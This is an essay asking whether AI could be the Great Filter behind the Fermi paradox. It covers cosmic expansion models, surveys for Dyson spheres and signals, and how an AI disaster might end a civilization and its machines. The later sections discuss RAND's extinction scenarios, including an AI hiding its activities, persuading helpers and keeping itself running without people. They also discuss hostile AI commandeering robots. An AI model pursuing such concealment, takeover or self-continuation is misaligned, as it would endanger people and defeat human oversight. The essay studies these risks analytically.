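*Eternity in six hours*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, extended the argument beyond the Milky Way. It argues that a civilization that already spans its star could relatively easily send colonizing probes to the entire reachable universe with modest energy and resources, and that humanity could probably do so in the foreseeable future. *What are the claims/arguments made in Eternity in Six Hours* notes that sending probes only to clusters of galaxies, and spreading out from there, could reduce the energy needed by a factor of a hundred or a thousand.

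If civilizations can spread between galaxies, we have to explain more than the emptiness of our own galaxy. According to SciTechDaily's account of the paper, we have to explain why no advanced civilization in billions of galaxies chose to expand.

The astronomer David Kipping's model puts numbers on this with only three inputs. They are how often an expansion starts in a galaxy (the spawn rate), how fast it travels, and the earliest time at which one can start. Each expansion grows as a sphere, and any galaxy it reaches stops producing observers like us. Let X be the expected number of expansions that started early enough, and close enough, to have taken over a given galaxy by now. The share of galaxies taken over is then

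f = 1 − e^(−X)

X is proportional to the spawn rate and very nearly proportional to the cube of the speed, because a front that travels twice as far covers eight times the volume. Kipping also accounts for the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread by moving galaxies apart.

He considers two start times. The cautious one is 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows 2.8 billion years for the first known rocky planets to appear and another 4.5 billion for evolution at Earth's pace. The other is 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, because there were probably older planets and faster evolution somewhere. At a tenth of the speed of light, half of all galaxies would be full of machines today if there were one expansion per 240,000 galaxies with the later start, or one per million with the earlier start. Near the speed of light, the earlier start requires only one per billion,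 a thousand times fewer, because the number required falls with the cube of the speed.

Following a single front helps explain the second of these figures. A front that set out 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang at a tenth of the speed of light would now have a radius of about 1.4 billion light years, measured in today's distances. A sphere of that size contains over 3 million galaxies at the density Kipping assumes. Fronts that start later reach fewer galaxies, so the average is nearer one million.

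This makes the problem for Garrett's proposal much worse. His optimistic figures give 100 million civilizations in the Milky Way's history. If other galaxies are similar, a million of them have produced 10¹⁴ civilizations, and only about one of these can have left an expanding successor for half the universe to still be free of them. That limits the share of civilizations that leave such a successor to about one in a hundred trillion, compared with about 7 in a billion if we consider only the Milky Way.

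One objection is that machines may have reached half of all galaxies, but not ours. Kipping replies that the half-full state is a tipping point, as the formula shows. When f is one half, X is 0.69. Ten times as many expansions would raise X to 6.9 and f to 99.9 per cent, while a tenth as many would leave 93 per cent of galaxies untouched. We don't know the spawn rate to within many powers of ten, so it would be a coincidence if it fell in the narrow range between these extremes.

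The tipping point, which Centauri Dreams compares to water turning to steam, is abrupt with respect to the spawn rate, but the filling itself would be slow. Even in a universe that wasn't expanding, going from half full to 99.9 per cent full would take another three-quarters or so of the time already passed, which means billions of years. Civilizations would have plenty of time to arise in the untouched half.

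Kipping's model also can't explain why expansions are so rare. The spawn rate could be low because life is rare, or because AI disasters destroy the machines along with their makers.

### Machines that travel almost as fast as their own light

The best reply to the visibility premise appeared in the comments on Lewis's post. If machines expand at nearly the speed of light, they arrive just behind the light that would have revealed them, so nobody sees them coming or survives to observe them afterwards.

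For a front that starts at distance d and travels at speed v, the warning time is the difference between its journey and the journey of its light:

delay = d × (1/v − 1/c)

Here c is the speed of light. The table applies this to a distance of 100,000 light years, roughly the width of the Galaxy, and also gives the energy needed to accelerate a 10-kilogram probe to each speed.

| Speed | Journey time | Warning time | Energy of a 10 kg probe |
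|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01c | 10 million years | 9.9 million years | 4.5 × 10¹³ joules |
| 0.1c | 1 million years | 900,000 years | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ joules |
| 0.5c | 200,000 years | 100,000 years | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ joules |
| 0.99c | 101,000 years | 1,000 years | 5.5 × 10¹⁸ joules |
| 0.999c | 100,100 years | 100 years | 1.9 × 10¹⁹ joules |

The commenter who proposed 0.999c noted that a civilization may spend less than 200 years between becoming detectable and building a superintelligence. At that speed, a civilization would have only 100 years of warning, so it would rarely catch an expansion in progress. At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization on the far side of the Galaxy could see the machines coming for longer than modern humans have existed.

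The energy is within reach, since the fastest probe in the table needs only about twelve days' worth of humanity's current use. Stopping the probe is harder. The commenters proposed magnetic fields, a second accelerator carried on board and even a small black hole flying ahead of the probe, but none of them worked out a method in detail. Dust is also a serious hazard. At 0.999c, a one-milligram grain would hit with the energy of more than 400 tonnes of TNT.

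Stopping would also lengthen the warning. If the machines paused for a year every 10 light years to build new probes, they would make 10,000 stops while crossing the Galaxy, and the warning would grow from 100 years to about 10,000. They could avoid this by launching probes straight at distant stars.

*AI X-risk is a possible solution to the Fermi Paradox* considers the extreme case of an AI that travels faster than light, which would make any warning impossible. Faster-than-light travel would need physics that nobody has found.

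But even perfect concealment doesn't explain why the machines aren't already here. At Garrett's rate of one new civilization a century, if one in a hundred produced an AI that spread at nearly the speed of light, the first such AI would appear after about 10,000 years on average. Its machines would fill the Galaxy within another 100,000. Perhaps a thousand civilizations would arise early enough to find no machines around them, but humanity would come after about 100 million others.

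One commenter made the general point that most civilizations with empty skies would have appeared much earlier than ours. Machines approaching at near-light speed would be hard to see, but their speed doesn't make them any less likely to have arrived already. We would still see an empty sky only if expansions also started so rarely that none had yet reached the Milky Way.

### Grabby aliens

Hanson and colleagues built a model around that combination in 2021. A "grabby" civilization, in their terms, expands, changes the appearance of the space it fills and prevents new civilizations from arising there. It could consist of living beings or of the AI that killed them. The model has three parameters, which Hanson and colleagues fit to what we know:

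- a power, n, which sets how steeply the chance of a grabby civilization rises with time
- a constant that sets how common they are
- the speed at which they expand

In the hard-steps view of evolution, a planet must pass n very unlikely steps, and the chance that it has passed all of them by time t grows roughly as tⁿ. The Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Robin Hanson* gives a middle estimate of at least six steps, based on two intervals in Earth's history. With n = 6, a planet with twice as much time is 64 times as likely to pass them all, and a planet with ten times as much is a million times as likely.

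Humanity seems to have arisen surprisingly early. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, points out that dwarf stars will go on shining for trillions of years, while the universe is less than 14 billion years old. If planets around them can support life, nearly all civilizations should arise in the distant future. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi Paradox* puts us among the first one per cent of civilizations of our type that will ever exist. In the model, we are early because grabby civilizations will eventually fill the universe, and a civilization like ours can arise only before they do. Hanson and colleagues therefore set the second parameter by treating our date as a typical one for a grabby civilization to arise.

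The speed is inferred from the fact that we see no expansions in the sky. Slow expansions would be visible long before they arrived, so many civilizations at our stage would see one, whereas most would see none if expansions are fast. This is the same delay as in the table, over much greater distances. Ignoring cosmic expansion, a front starting a billion light years away gives a billion years of warning if it travels at half the speed of light, but only about 10 million at 99% of the speed of light.

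From these fits, Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the volume of the universe, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. They also estimate that each grabby civilization will eventually control about 100,000 to 30 million galaxies.

The hard steps already make civilizations rare, so we would see an empty sky even if every civilization at our stage went on to expand, and no late filter is needed to explain it. If AI killed its makers every time but the machines kept expanding, the sky would look the same as if the makers had survived.

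The model doesn't rule out a late filter either. Hanson and colleagues calculate that we should expect even one other civilization to have existed in our galaxy's history only if a civilization's chance of becoming grabby is about one in 10,000 or less. So AI could be silencing a great many civilizations, but the model fits our observations without assuming they exist.

Kipping objects that Hanson's argument relies on hard steps, whose existence Mills and colleagues dispute. Without hard steps, there is less reason to think that most civilizations will arise in the distant future, and so less need for a deadline. Aaronson also argues that if expanding civilizations will eventually contain trillions of times more experience than places like Earth, it is odd that we live outside one. Hanson takes this as given.

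His estimate that the universe is about half full also looks like the coincidence Kipping warned about. It is less of a coincidence in the grabby model, because civilizations like ours become common at about the time the grabby ones are taking over, and then stop appearing. But that explanation depends on the spawn rate rising steeply with time, whereas Kipping assumes it is constant.

### The premise that matters most

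The argument depends mostly on the second premise. The third would hold even if Tipler's machines took ten times as long as he estimated, because they would still cross the Galaxy in a fifth of its lifetime. Someone who rejects it has to argue that self-replication or interstellar travel is practically impossible, not just slow or expensive. But the ability to reach other stars makes no difference if no surviving AI has any use for them. The evidence for the second premise is an argument about an AI's goals, and nobody has observed an AI with the freedom to act on such goals.

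The first premise is weak because AI could destroy a civilization without being a capable opponent. In Garrett's nuclear war, the AI systems that set off the exchange may be unable to build starships. The objection doesn't apply to such a war, so the case for AI as the Great Filter is stronger if it relies on accidents and wars rather than a takeover by a superintelligence.

The fourth premise is weak because it relies on a guess about alien engineering. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* predicts small, quiet probes rather than rebuilt galaxies, and astronomers have searched only part of the sky for either. The local version avoids that problem, but it assumes the machines would have made Earth uninhabitable. If they left one quiet probe in the Solar System and moved on, we could be here without knowing about it.

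## What astronomical searches have and have not ruled out

Whether we should have noticed machines spreading through space depends on where astronomers have looked and how faint a sign they could have detected. Machines that used a large share of a galaxy's starlight would stand out in existing searches, but every search so far would probably have missed machines that sent one small probe to each star and then did little else.

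### Why heavy users of starlight glow

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilization might surround its star with structures that capture the star's light. Astronomers now call any large set of these structures a Dyson sphere, even a loose swarm of satellites.

The collectors can't hide the energy they take in. Machines may use it to compute or to move things, but nearly all of it ends up as heat, and they would keep getting hotter if they didn't shed it. As *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) explains, energy is conserved, so the star's whole output still has to leave the system. Many surveys keep track of it with a simple balance:

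α + ε = γ + ν

Here α is the starlight that the machines absorb, ε is the energy they get from other sources, γ is their waste heat, and ν is the energy that leaves in some other form, such as radio beams. All four are expressed as fractions of the total starlight. Astronomers usually assume in surveys that ε and ν are negligible, so that the waste heat equals the starlight absorbed.

A complete shell around the Sun at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, would have a radius 1.7 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. It would glow most strongly at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, in the mid-infrared, while sunlight peaks near 0.5 micrometres. NASA's WISE satellite mapped the whole sky at four infrared wavelengths from 3.4 to 22 micrometres, so it can detect waste heat at temperatures between about 100 and 600 kelvin.

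Colder machines would be harder for WISE to see, but they would need much more surface to radiate the same heat. A shell at 100 kelvin needs 81 times the area of one at 300 kelvin. In 2016 Brian Lacki looked for the extreme case, a galaxy enclosed by a screen barely warmer than the afterglow of the Big Bang. Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026) report in *The Ĝ Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* that he found none in the Planck satellite's catalogue, in a search that covered about three million galaxies. They point out that this excludes only galaxies that are both completely enclosed and very cold.

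### Whole galaxies

The best-known search for warmer machines is G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies). Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, used WISE data on about 100,000 galaxies near enough to look like more than points. They modeled each galaxy as only old stars and alien waste heat, and calculated how much waste heat would account for its infrared light. Real galaxies also contain dust, which absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so the method overestimates the alien share and gives a cautious upper limit.

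Griffith and colleagues found no galaxy that could be turning more than 85 per cent of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty could be turning more than 50 per cent, but the team thinks these are dusty galaxies where many stars are forming, though it hadn't rigorously checked. The 85 per cent limit assumes that the machines run on starlight. If they had another source of energy and left the stars uncovered, the same observations would allow waste heat of up to 5.7 times the galaxy's starlight (85 divided by 15).

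The search found no galaxy among 100,000 in which machines use more than 85 per cent of the starlight, so we can be 95 per cent confident that they do so in fewer than 3 in 100,000 such galaxies. If the true share were f, the chance of finding none would be (1 − f)^100,000, which falls to 5 per cent when f is 3 in 100,000. Even if machines explained all fifty suspicious galaxies, they would use more than 50 per cent of the starlight in only one galaxy in 2,000.

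That is strong evidence against machines that rebuild whole galaxies, but half of a galaxy's starlight is an enormous amount to use. The team's paper *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) had predicted a much lower limit, near 25 per cent, but ordinary dusty galaxies kept it higher.

Comparing infrared with radio emission can help distinguish waste heat from dust, because star formation produces both, whereas waste heat would add only infrared. However, *Searching for Kardashev Type III civilisations from High q-Value Sources* (2021) found that galaxies with an unusually high ratio of infrared to radio emission had much the same infrared spectrum as ordinary spirals.

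Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, claim a much tighter limit from 19,617 galaxies. They count all of a galaxy's light at 12 or 22 micrometres as possible waste heat, and conclude that at most 0.016 per cent of nearby galaxies turn starlight equal to 21 per cent or more of the Milky Way's total into heat at 300 kelvin.

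The conclusion is too strong. The percentage is 3 divided by the number of galaxies that are too faint in the infrared to hide machines on that scale. A galaxy that contained such machines would be too bright to count, so the calculation would exclude it rather than treat it as a detection. Dividing 3 by 0.000161 gives about 18,600 galaxies, which leaves roughly 1,000, or 5 per cent of the sample, bright enough to hide such machines. Dust probably explains their brightness, but this method can't distinguish dust from machines. Curtis and colleagues also object that the survey leaves out galaxies with the colours of a bright central black hole or a burst of star formation, which a galaxy full of machines might share.

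Curtis and colleagues address the dust problem directly, though in only 129 galaxies. They fit a single model of each galaxy's stars, gas, dust, central black hole and any Dyson spheres to its brightness in 24 bands from the ultraviolet to the mid-infrared. The visible and ultraviolet light shows how many stars there are and how much dust is dimming them, so they can predict how brightly the dust should glow in the infrared. Any infrared light beyond that prediction could be a sign of Dyson spheres.

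Curtis and colleagues tested their method on 11 versions of each galaxy's data, with simulated Dyson spheres absorbing between 0 and 50 per cent of the starlight. In galaxies where few new stars are forming, they could detect spheres that absorbed at least about 4 or 5 per cent. None of the real galaxies' data fitted better with Dyson spheres than without them. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies contain machines absorbing a quarter of the starlight. Because they studied so few galaxies, they can say less than G-HAT about how rare such machines are, but they could have detected machines that absorb much less starlight.

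### How much could a galaxy hide?

A galaxy full of civilizations like ours would fall far below even a threshold of 4 per cent. Huang and colleagues take the Milky Way's starlight to be 30 billion times the Sun's output, so 4 per cent of it equals the output of 1.2 billion Suns. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts. If every one of 100 billion stars had a civilization using that much energy, the total would be 2 × 10²⁴ watts, or about half of one per cent of the Sun's output. The waste heat would be some 200 billion times too faint for Curtis and colleagues to detect.

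Machines could even surround most of a galaxy's stars without crossing the threshold. Lacki has pointed out that small stars are the natural choice for anyone who wants a lasting supply of energy, because they are numerous and live far longer than bright ones. If machines completely enclosed 70 billion red dwarfs, each a hundredth as bright as the Sun, they would be using the light of 700 million Suns, only about 2 per cent of the galaxy's total.

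Griffith and colleagues argue that a species able to surround its star could easily travel to others. Humanity's solar panels fall short of covering the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while its most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. They take this as a reason to expect spacefaring species to fill their galaxies soon. But if travel is so much easier than surrounding a star, machines could spread through a galaxy long before they used enough of its light for us to notice.

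### Collectors around single stars

Project Hephaistos searches for Dyson spheres around individual stars in the Milky Way, so it could find machines that had reached only a few stars, or an AI that had surrounded only its home star. *Project Hephaistos – II* (Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues, 2024) began with about 5 million stars within roughly 1,000 light years. It compared their visible and infrared brightness with 220,745 models of stars with Dyson spheres. The modelled spheres blocked at least 10 per cent of the star's light and had temperatures from 100 to 700 kelvin.

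About 320,000 of the stars were detected at both 12 and 22 micrometres, and 11,243 of those matched a model well. Suazo and colleagues then removed stars in dusty clouds, probable young stars and unreliable measurements, which left 368. When they inspected the images by eye, they found that 328 of these overlapped with another object. Only seven candidates, labelled A to G, remained at the end of the process, and all are red dwarfs.

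Within weeks, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024) cast doubt on the candidates in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, reporting radio sources close to A, B and G. They proposed that distant galaxies wrapped in hot dust happened to lie almost directly behind the stars. Such galaxies are faint in visible light but bright in the mid-infrared, and WISE's images are too blurred to separate one from a star a few arcseconds away (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The same team then used sharper radio images to identify the source near G as a galaxy with an active black hole in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025).

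Observations with the James Webb Space Telescope then settled two more cases, D and E. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) report in *Project Hephaistos – IV* that a distant galaxy appears about one arcsecond from each star on the sky. At 15 micrometres, D's star supplies only about 2 per cent of the light WISE had attributed to D. A Dyson sphere of the predicted temperature would look less than a hundredth of an arcsecond wide at the star's distance, so the telescope would have shown a single point.

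In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) examined older images of the candidates other than G, and of three later candidates, H, I and J. They checked whether the infrared light was centred on the star and looked for faint neighbours. The table combines their results with the radio and Webb observations.

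| Candidates | Evidence for a background object |
|---|---|
| D, E | Webb images show a galaxy about 1 arcsecond away |
| G | Radio images show an active galaxy about 5 arcseconds away |
| B, C | Strong evidence in older data |
| A | Suggestive evidence, including a radio source |
| F, H, J | Marginal evidence |
| I | None so far |

D had also looked clean in the older images, so the lack of evidence against I doesn't count for much.

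Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 80,000 that a suitable galaxy lies within 3.25 arcseconds of a star, and applied it only to stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which gives two or three cases. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that some stars were in that group only because a background galaxy had made them look brighter, so the chance should have been applied to all 5 million stars. That gives about 60 cases, although the later checks would have removed many of them.

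It is less certain that dusty galaxies can explain every candidate. Ren, Garrett and Siemion said they could, using a density of 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square arcsecond. The units appear to be wrong, because the published count that Zackrisson and colleagues use, 0.032 per square degree, equals 9 × 10⁻⁶ per square *arcminute*, which is 3,600 times lower. At that density, there would be too few dusty galaxies to explain every candidate, by a factor of at least 15. But the count covers only bright dusty galaxies, and Zackrisson and colleagues think that fainter ones could be numerous enough.

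Project Hephaistos has not confirmed any Dyson spheres, and it can set only loose limits on how many exist. An earlier paper, *Project Hephaistos I* (2022), used data on more than 100 million stars. In the most favourable case, it found that at most about one star in 100,000 has a Dyson sphere. If that limit held throughout the Milky Way, there could still be a million of them.

### Radio and laser signals

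A radio search can find a civilization that uses very little energy, but only if the civilization sends a strong enough signal toward us, at a frequency and time the search covers. In 2018 the astronomer Jason Wright and two colleagues combined conditions like these into an eight-dimensional search space and estimated that the large radio surveys had covered about 6 parts in 10¹⁸ of it, comparable to searching one large hot tub's worth of water out of all Earth's oceans. Even if later surveys had covered a million times as much, the share would be 6 parts in a trillion.

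The fraction depends on how the search space is defined, and even a small sample can rule out something very common. One survey that Garrett cites observed 1,327 nearby stars at frequencies between 1.10 and 3.45 gigahertz and found no transmissions. If it would have detected any star transmitting strongly towards us at the time, then fewer than about one star in 440 does so. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, there could still be more than 200 million transmitters.

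Garrett adds that radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars. Powerful directed signals, such as military radar, would be easier to detect. An AI trying to be detected might build a beacon, but one communicating only with its own probes would have little reason to broadcast.

It might use lasers instead, and we would almost never intercept them. After 100 light years, the beam from a laser with a ten-metre mirror and a wavelength of one micrometre is still narrower than the distance from the Earth to the Sun. An observer in a random direction has less than a one in a quadrillion chance of being inside it. Laser searches therefore mainly test whether anyone is deliberately signalling to us.

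### Artefacts in the Solar System

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* argues that quiet probes from any old civilization within reach should have arrived here or at neighbouring stars, and treats their absence as evidence. But nobody has searched well enough to show that they are absent. Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu concluded in 2012 that searches of the Solar System were too incomplete to rule out alien artefacts.

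The 10-kilogram probe from the previous section would be hard to find. If it were as dense as a typical small satellite, it would be about 20 centimetres across. The sharpest camera on NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has pixels about 50 centimetres wide on the Moon's surface, so the probe would fit inside one pixel. The sharpest camera orbiting Mars has pixels about 30 centimetres wide but has photographed only a few per cent of the planet, and maps of the rest have pixels several metres wide.

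The Moon and Mars are well mapped, but the asteroid belt is not. A dark object ten metres across in the belt would be hundreds of times too faint for the Vera Rubin Observatory, which surveys the sky from Chile, to detect in a single exposure. A probe could also be buried, or look so much like a rock that nobody examined its image further. Astronomers are much less likely to have missed large, bright structures on the Moon.

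### What present data exclude

Machines that never leave their planet are even harder to find. Even if they used all the starlight falling on a planet like Earth, that would be about 200 million times less than the threshold Suazo and colleagues used, which was a tenth of a star's light. NASA's planned Habitable Worlds Observatory should be able to photograph Earth-like planets directly, but its main purpose is to look for gases linked to life.

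| Type of expansion | What the searches exclude | What could still be there |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy-wide energy use | Use of more than 85% of the starlight in all but about 3 in 100,000 nearby galaxies (Griffith and colleagues), and of 25% in all but 2.6% (Curtis and colleagues) | Machines throughout a galaxy that use less than a few per cent of its starlight |
| Scattered stellar collectors | Nearly complete, warm Dyson spheres around more than about 1 star in 100,000, in the most favourable case | Up to a million Dyson spheres in the Milky Way, and more if they are thin or cold |
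| Small probes | Almost nothing beyond large, obvious structures on well-mapped surfaces | Probes around any star, including the Sun |
| Planet-bound machine remnant | Strong radio transmitters aimed at Earth during the observations, around most of the few thousand stars surveyed closely | Silent machines on almost any planet outside the Solar System |

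## How an AI disaster could end the machines as well as their makers

An AI that perishes along with its makers can't spread, so this outcome escapes Hanson's objection that a hostile superintelligence should be visible. Craig Walton, in *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, thinks it is the more reasonable kind of AI filter. Walton, an earth scientist, finds it contrived to suppose that an AI would wipe out its makers and then never expand, so he thinks an AI filter would have to kill the machines as well. (He prefers another explanation, that humanity is the first species in the Galaxy to get this far.)

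An AI disaster could end both a civilization and its machines in two ways. The civilization might destroy itself in a war that AI helped to start or made more deadly, and the machines would then stop because nobody had built them to run without people. Or an AI might turn on its makers, or cause a catastrophe by itself, before machines could keep themselves running.

### A war that AI makes worse

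An AI can help cause a war without having goals of its own, or even being very capable. In a book chapter on military AI, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke focus on swarms of autonomous weapons and the use of AI with nuclear weapons. They outline six ways that AI used in, around or against nuclear forces could make escalation more likely. AI could also help people engineer diseases.

Maas and colleagues ask whether military AI is a global catastrophic risk in its own right or only contributes to one. The same question applies to AI as a Great Filter. On Earth, nuclear weapons arrived decades before AI that could do much with them. If nuclear weapons had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of ending a civilization, they would end 39 per cent of civilizations within a century. If AI doubled the yearly risk, the total would rise to 63 per cent, but most of those civilizations would have ended within the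 century even without AI.

To be the main filter, AI would have to turn a danger that nearly every civilization survives into one that almost none does. For example, it might raise the yearly risk 2,000-fold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5. Over a century, the first risk would end about one civilization in a hundred, and the second would end all but about two in ten billion. Calling the danger "more likely to escalate" does not imply an increase anywhere near that large.

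The sky would be equally empty whether we blamed AI or the weapons. The distinction still matters, because a civilization that gave up AI would escape an AI filter but would still have to survive its weapons.

### Could it kill everyone?

RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy, has studied whether AI could drive humanity extinct. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count a collapse that left survivors. Their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, covers nuclear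 war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the planet.

The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter, because humans are so numerous and widely spread.

They worried more about disease, which they couldn't rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. A combination of pathogens might come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.

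Global heating came closest to disproving the RAND team's hypothesis. Some industrial gases warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Enough of them could leave people with nowhere to live. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the team as unsure what part AI would play in this.

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI would fail unless it had all of the following:

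- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

The idea that makers and machines die together has a serious problem, because an AI would need to operate without people to finish killing them. If it can do that, it outlives its makers, and we again have to explain why it doesn't spread through space. If it can't, by RAND's reasoning it breaks down before everyone is dead. RAND considered an AI that used drones to spread a disease, and expected that the infrastructure it ran on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

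Heating may be an exception. Greenhouse gases would go on warming the planet long after the AI had lost power, so it might not need to hunt down survivors. The Sociable's list of minimum capabilities for this scenario doesn't include surviving without people. But RAND thinks nobody could cause heating on this scale by accident. The AI would have to aim at extinction and hide a huge chemical industry while it did so. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain why an AI would do this, because an AI with reasons to keep itself running would be ruining the civilization that supplies its electricity.

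Vermeer says that none of the extinction scenarios could happen by accident, which is a problem for Garrett's nuclear war scenario. An accidental war would easily explain why no machines survive, but it probably wouldn't kill everyone.

RAND looked at only three kinds of threat, all familiar, and a superintelligence might find others. The team also acknowledged that an attacker could combine methods. A permanent collapse would be as much of a filter as extinction, so a lot depends on what the survivors could rebuild.

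### What an AI would need to live without people

AI systems are self-sufficient if they can power, repair and replace their own hardware without people. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI research organization METR, proposed a strict test for this in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. To pass, AI systems would have to be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

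If an AI disaster killed everyone today, the machines would stop working too. Electricity would fail first, because people run the power stations, bring them fuel and replace the parts that break. The chips would fail next. AI processors last about five to seven years, according to a post by the research group AI Impacts. To replace them, machines would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch circuits into the wafers, and put up the buildings and power supplies for the finished chips. Only a few companies can do each step, in different parts of the world, and much of what they know is in their engineers' heads.

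The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this last point in a debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. He thought that if everyone who works in the chip industry disappeared, leaving the machines and the textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to get the factories running again. Cotra answered that companies will train AI on that unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable. An AI good enough at learning could also start with the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

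They also disagreed about how many people an AI-run economy would still need. Cotra suggested that a few thousand might be enough, alongside millions of robots. Lee thought it would need far more, perhaps tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't do are scattered all over the world. For example, someone has to fix a jammed machine at a mine in Chile, and someone else has to crawl under a floor to connect a cable.

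But an AI that had just lost its makers wouldn't need the whole economy at once. It would have every chip they left behind. If it ran only one per cent of them at a time, and each lasted six years, the stock would last for 600 years. Unused chips also age, so the real figure would be lower, but even a century would give it a long time to learn to make simpler chips. Solar panels can supply power for decades. A commenter on the AI Impacts post similarly objects that it overlooks partial solutions that an AI would look for if it wanted to survive.

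So an AI that had not yet passed Cotra's test could still outlive its makers. It would need enough power and working robots to keep going until it could make its own replacements.

### How soon might that be?

Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years, and possible within five. Lee thinks the chance of this happening within 20 years is less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

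Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their AI than by their bodies, so better AI would quickly make them useful. Lee doubts that today's robots have good enough hands, and stresses how often the robots break. He wrote about delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere, but six years later they hadn't. He thinks it could take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to a hundred million cheap, reliable robots.

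Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*, and output has been doubling every six months. At that pace it would reach 500,000 a year in about two and a half years. The current supply of one component, a precision gearbox, would cap output at roughly that level, although Epoch AI expects the limit to rise. If it didn't, supplying a machine economy that needed ten million robots would take 20 years, even if none broke.

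In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder expects the wait to be much shorter once AI can do human mental work. He used American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Today, there is little point in building more factories than people can staff, but if machines could do all the work, the economy could put most of its output into more factories and robots. Binder calculates that it could then double in size roughly every year, or in less than two years allowing for construction time.

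Growth would be slower at first, because hardly any of the robots and automated factories exist yet. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double, and another two to double again. Robot production would reach tens of millions a year within a few years.

He also argues that a few jobs that only people can do wouldn't hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, they could all move to those tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This is a good argument about growth, but even an enormous economy would stop if an AI killed the people doing those tasks. Machines become self-sufficient only when they can do every essential task or find a way around it. Binder expects people to have automated the remaining tasks by the time the economy has grown that much.

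The change could also be sudden, since people may build the robots for ordinary work long before any AI can make full use of them. Another RAND paper, on robotics, warns that a software update may be enough to turn millions of robots into bodies for a hostile AI.

### The dangerous interval

An AI disaster can destroy both makers and machines if it happens after AI becomes able to end a civilization but before AI can operate without that civilization. A later disaster that killed the makers would probably leave the machines running.

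If the chance of such a disaster is h each year, and the interval lasts D years, the chance of getting through it is

(1 − h)^D

If a civilization faces a 1 per cent risk of destruction each year for 20 years, its chance of surviving is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 per cent. About 18 per cent of civilizations would therefore be lost. That would be a dreadful risk for Earth, but it would hardly reduce the number of civilizations in the Galaxy.

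The table shows how much worse the risk would have to be. The last column uses Garrett's optimistic figure for how many civilizations arise. Under that figure, no more than about 7 in a billion civilizations can leave an expanding successor.

| Chance of disaster each year | Share lost in 20 years | Length of interval that lets only 7 in a billion through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | About 1,870 years |
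| 10% | 88% | About 180 years |
| 50% | 99.9999% | About 27 years |

The risk would have to be about 61 per cent a year for so few civilizations to survive 20 years. These figures are a little too strict, because some of the survivors would choose not to expand, or would die later of something else. But even if only one in a thousand survivors expanded, no more than about 7 in a million civilizations could get through the interval.

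Slow progress in robotics makes AI a better candidate for the filter, because machines would depend on people for longer. Suppose AI became able to end civilization today, and the risk that it would do so was again 1 per cent a year. If machines became self-sufficient in ten years, as Cotra thinks more likely than not, the total risk would be about 10 per cent. With Lee's median of 50 years, it would be 39 per cent. Both figures are far too low for AI to be the Great Filter.

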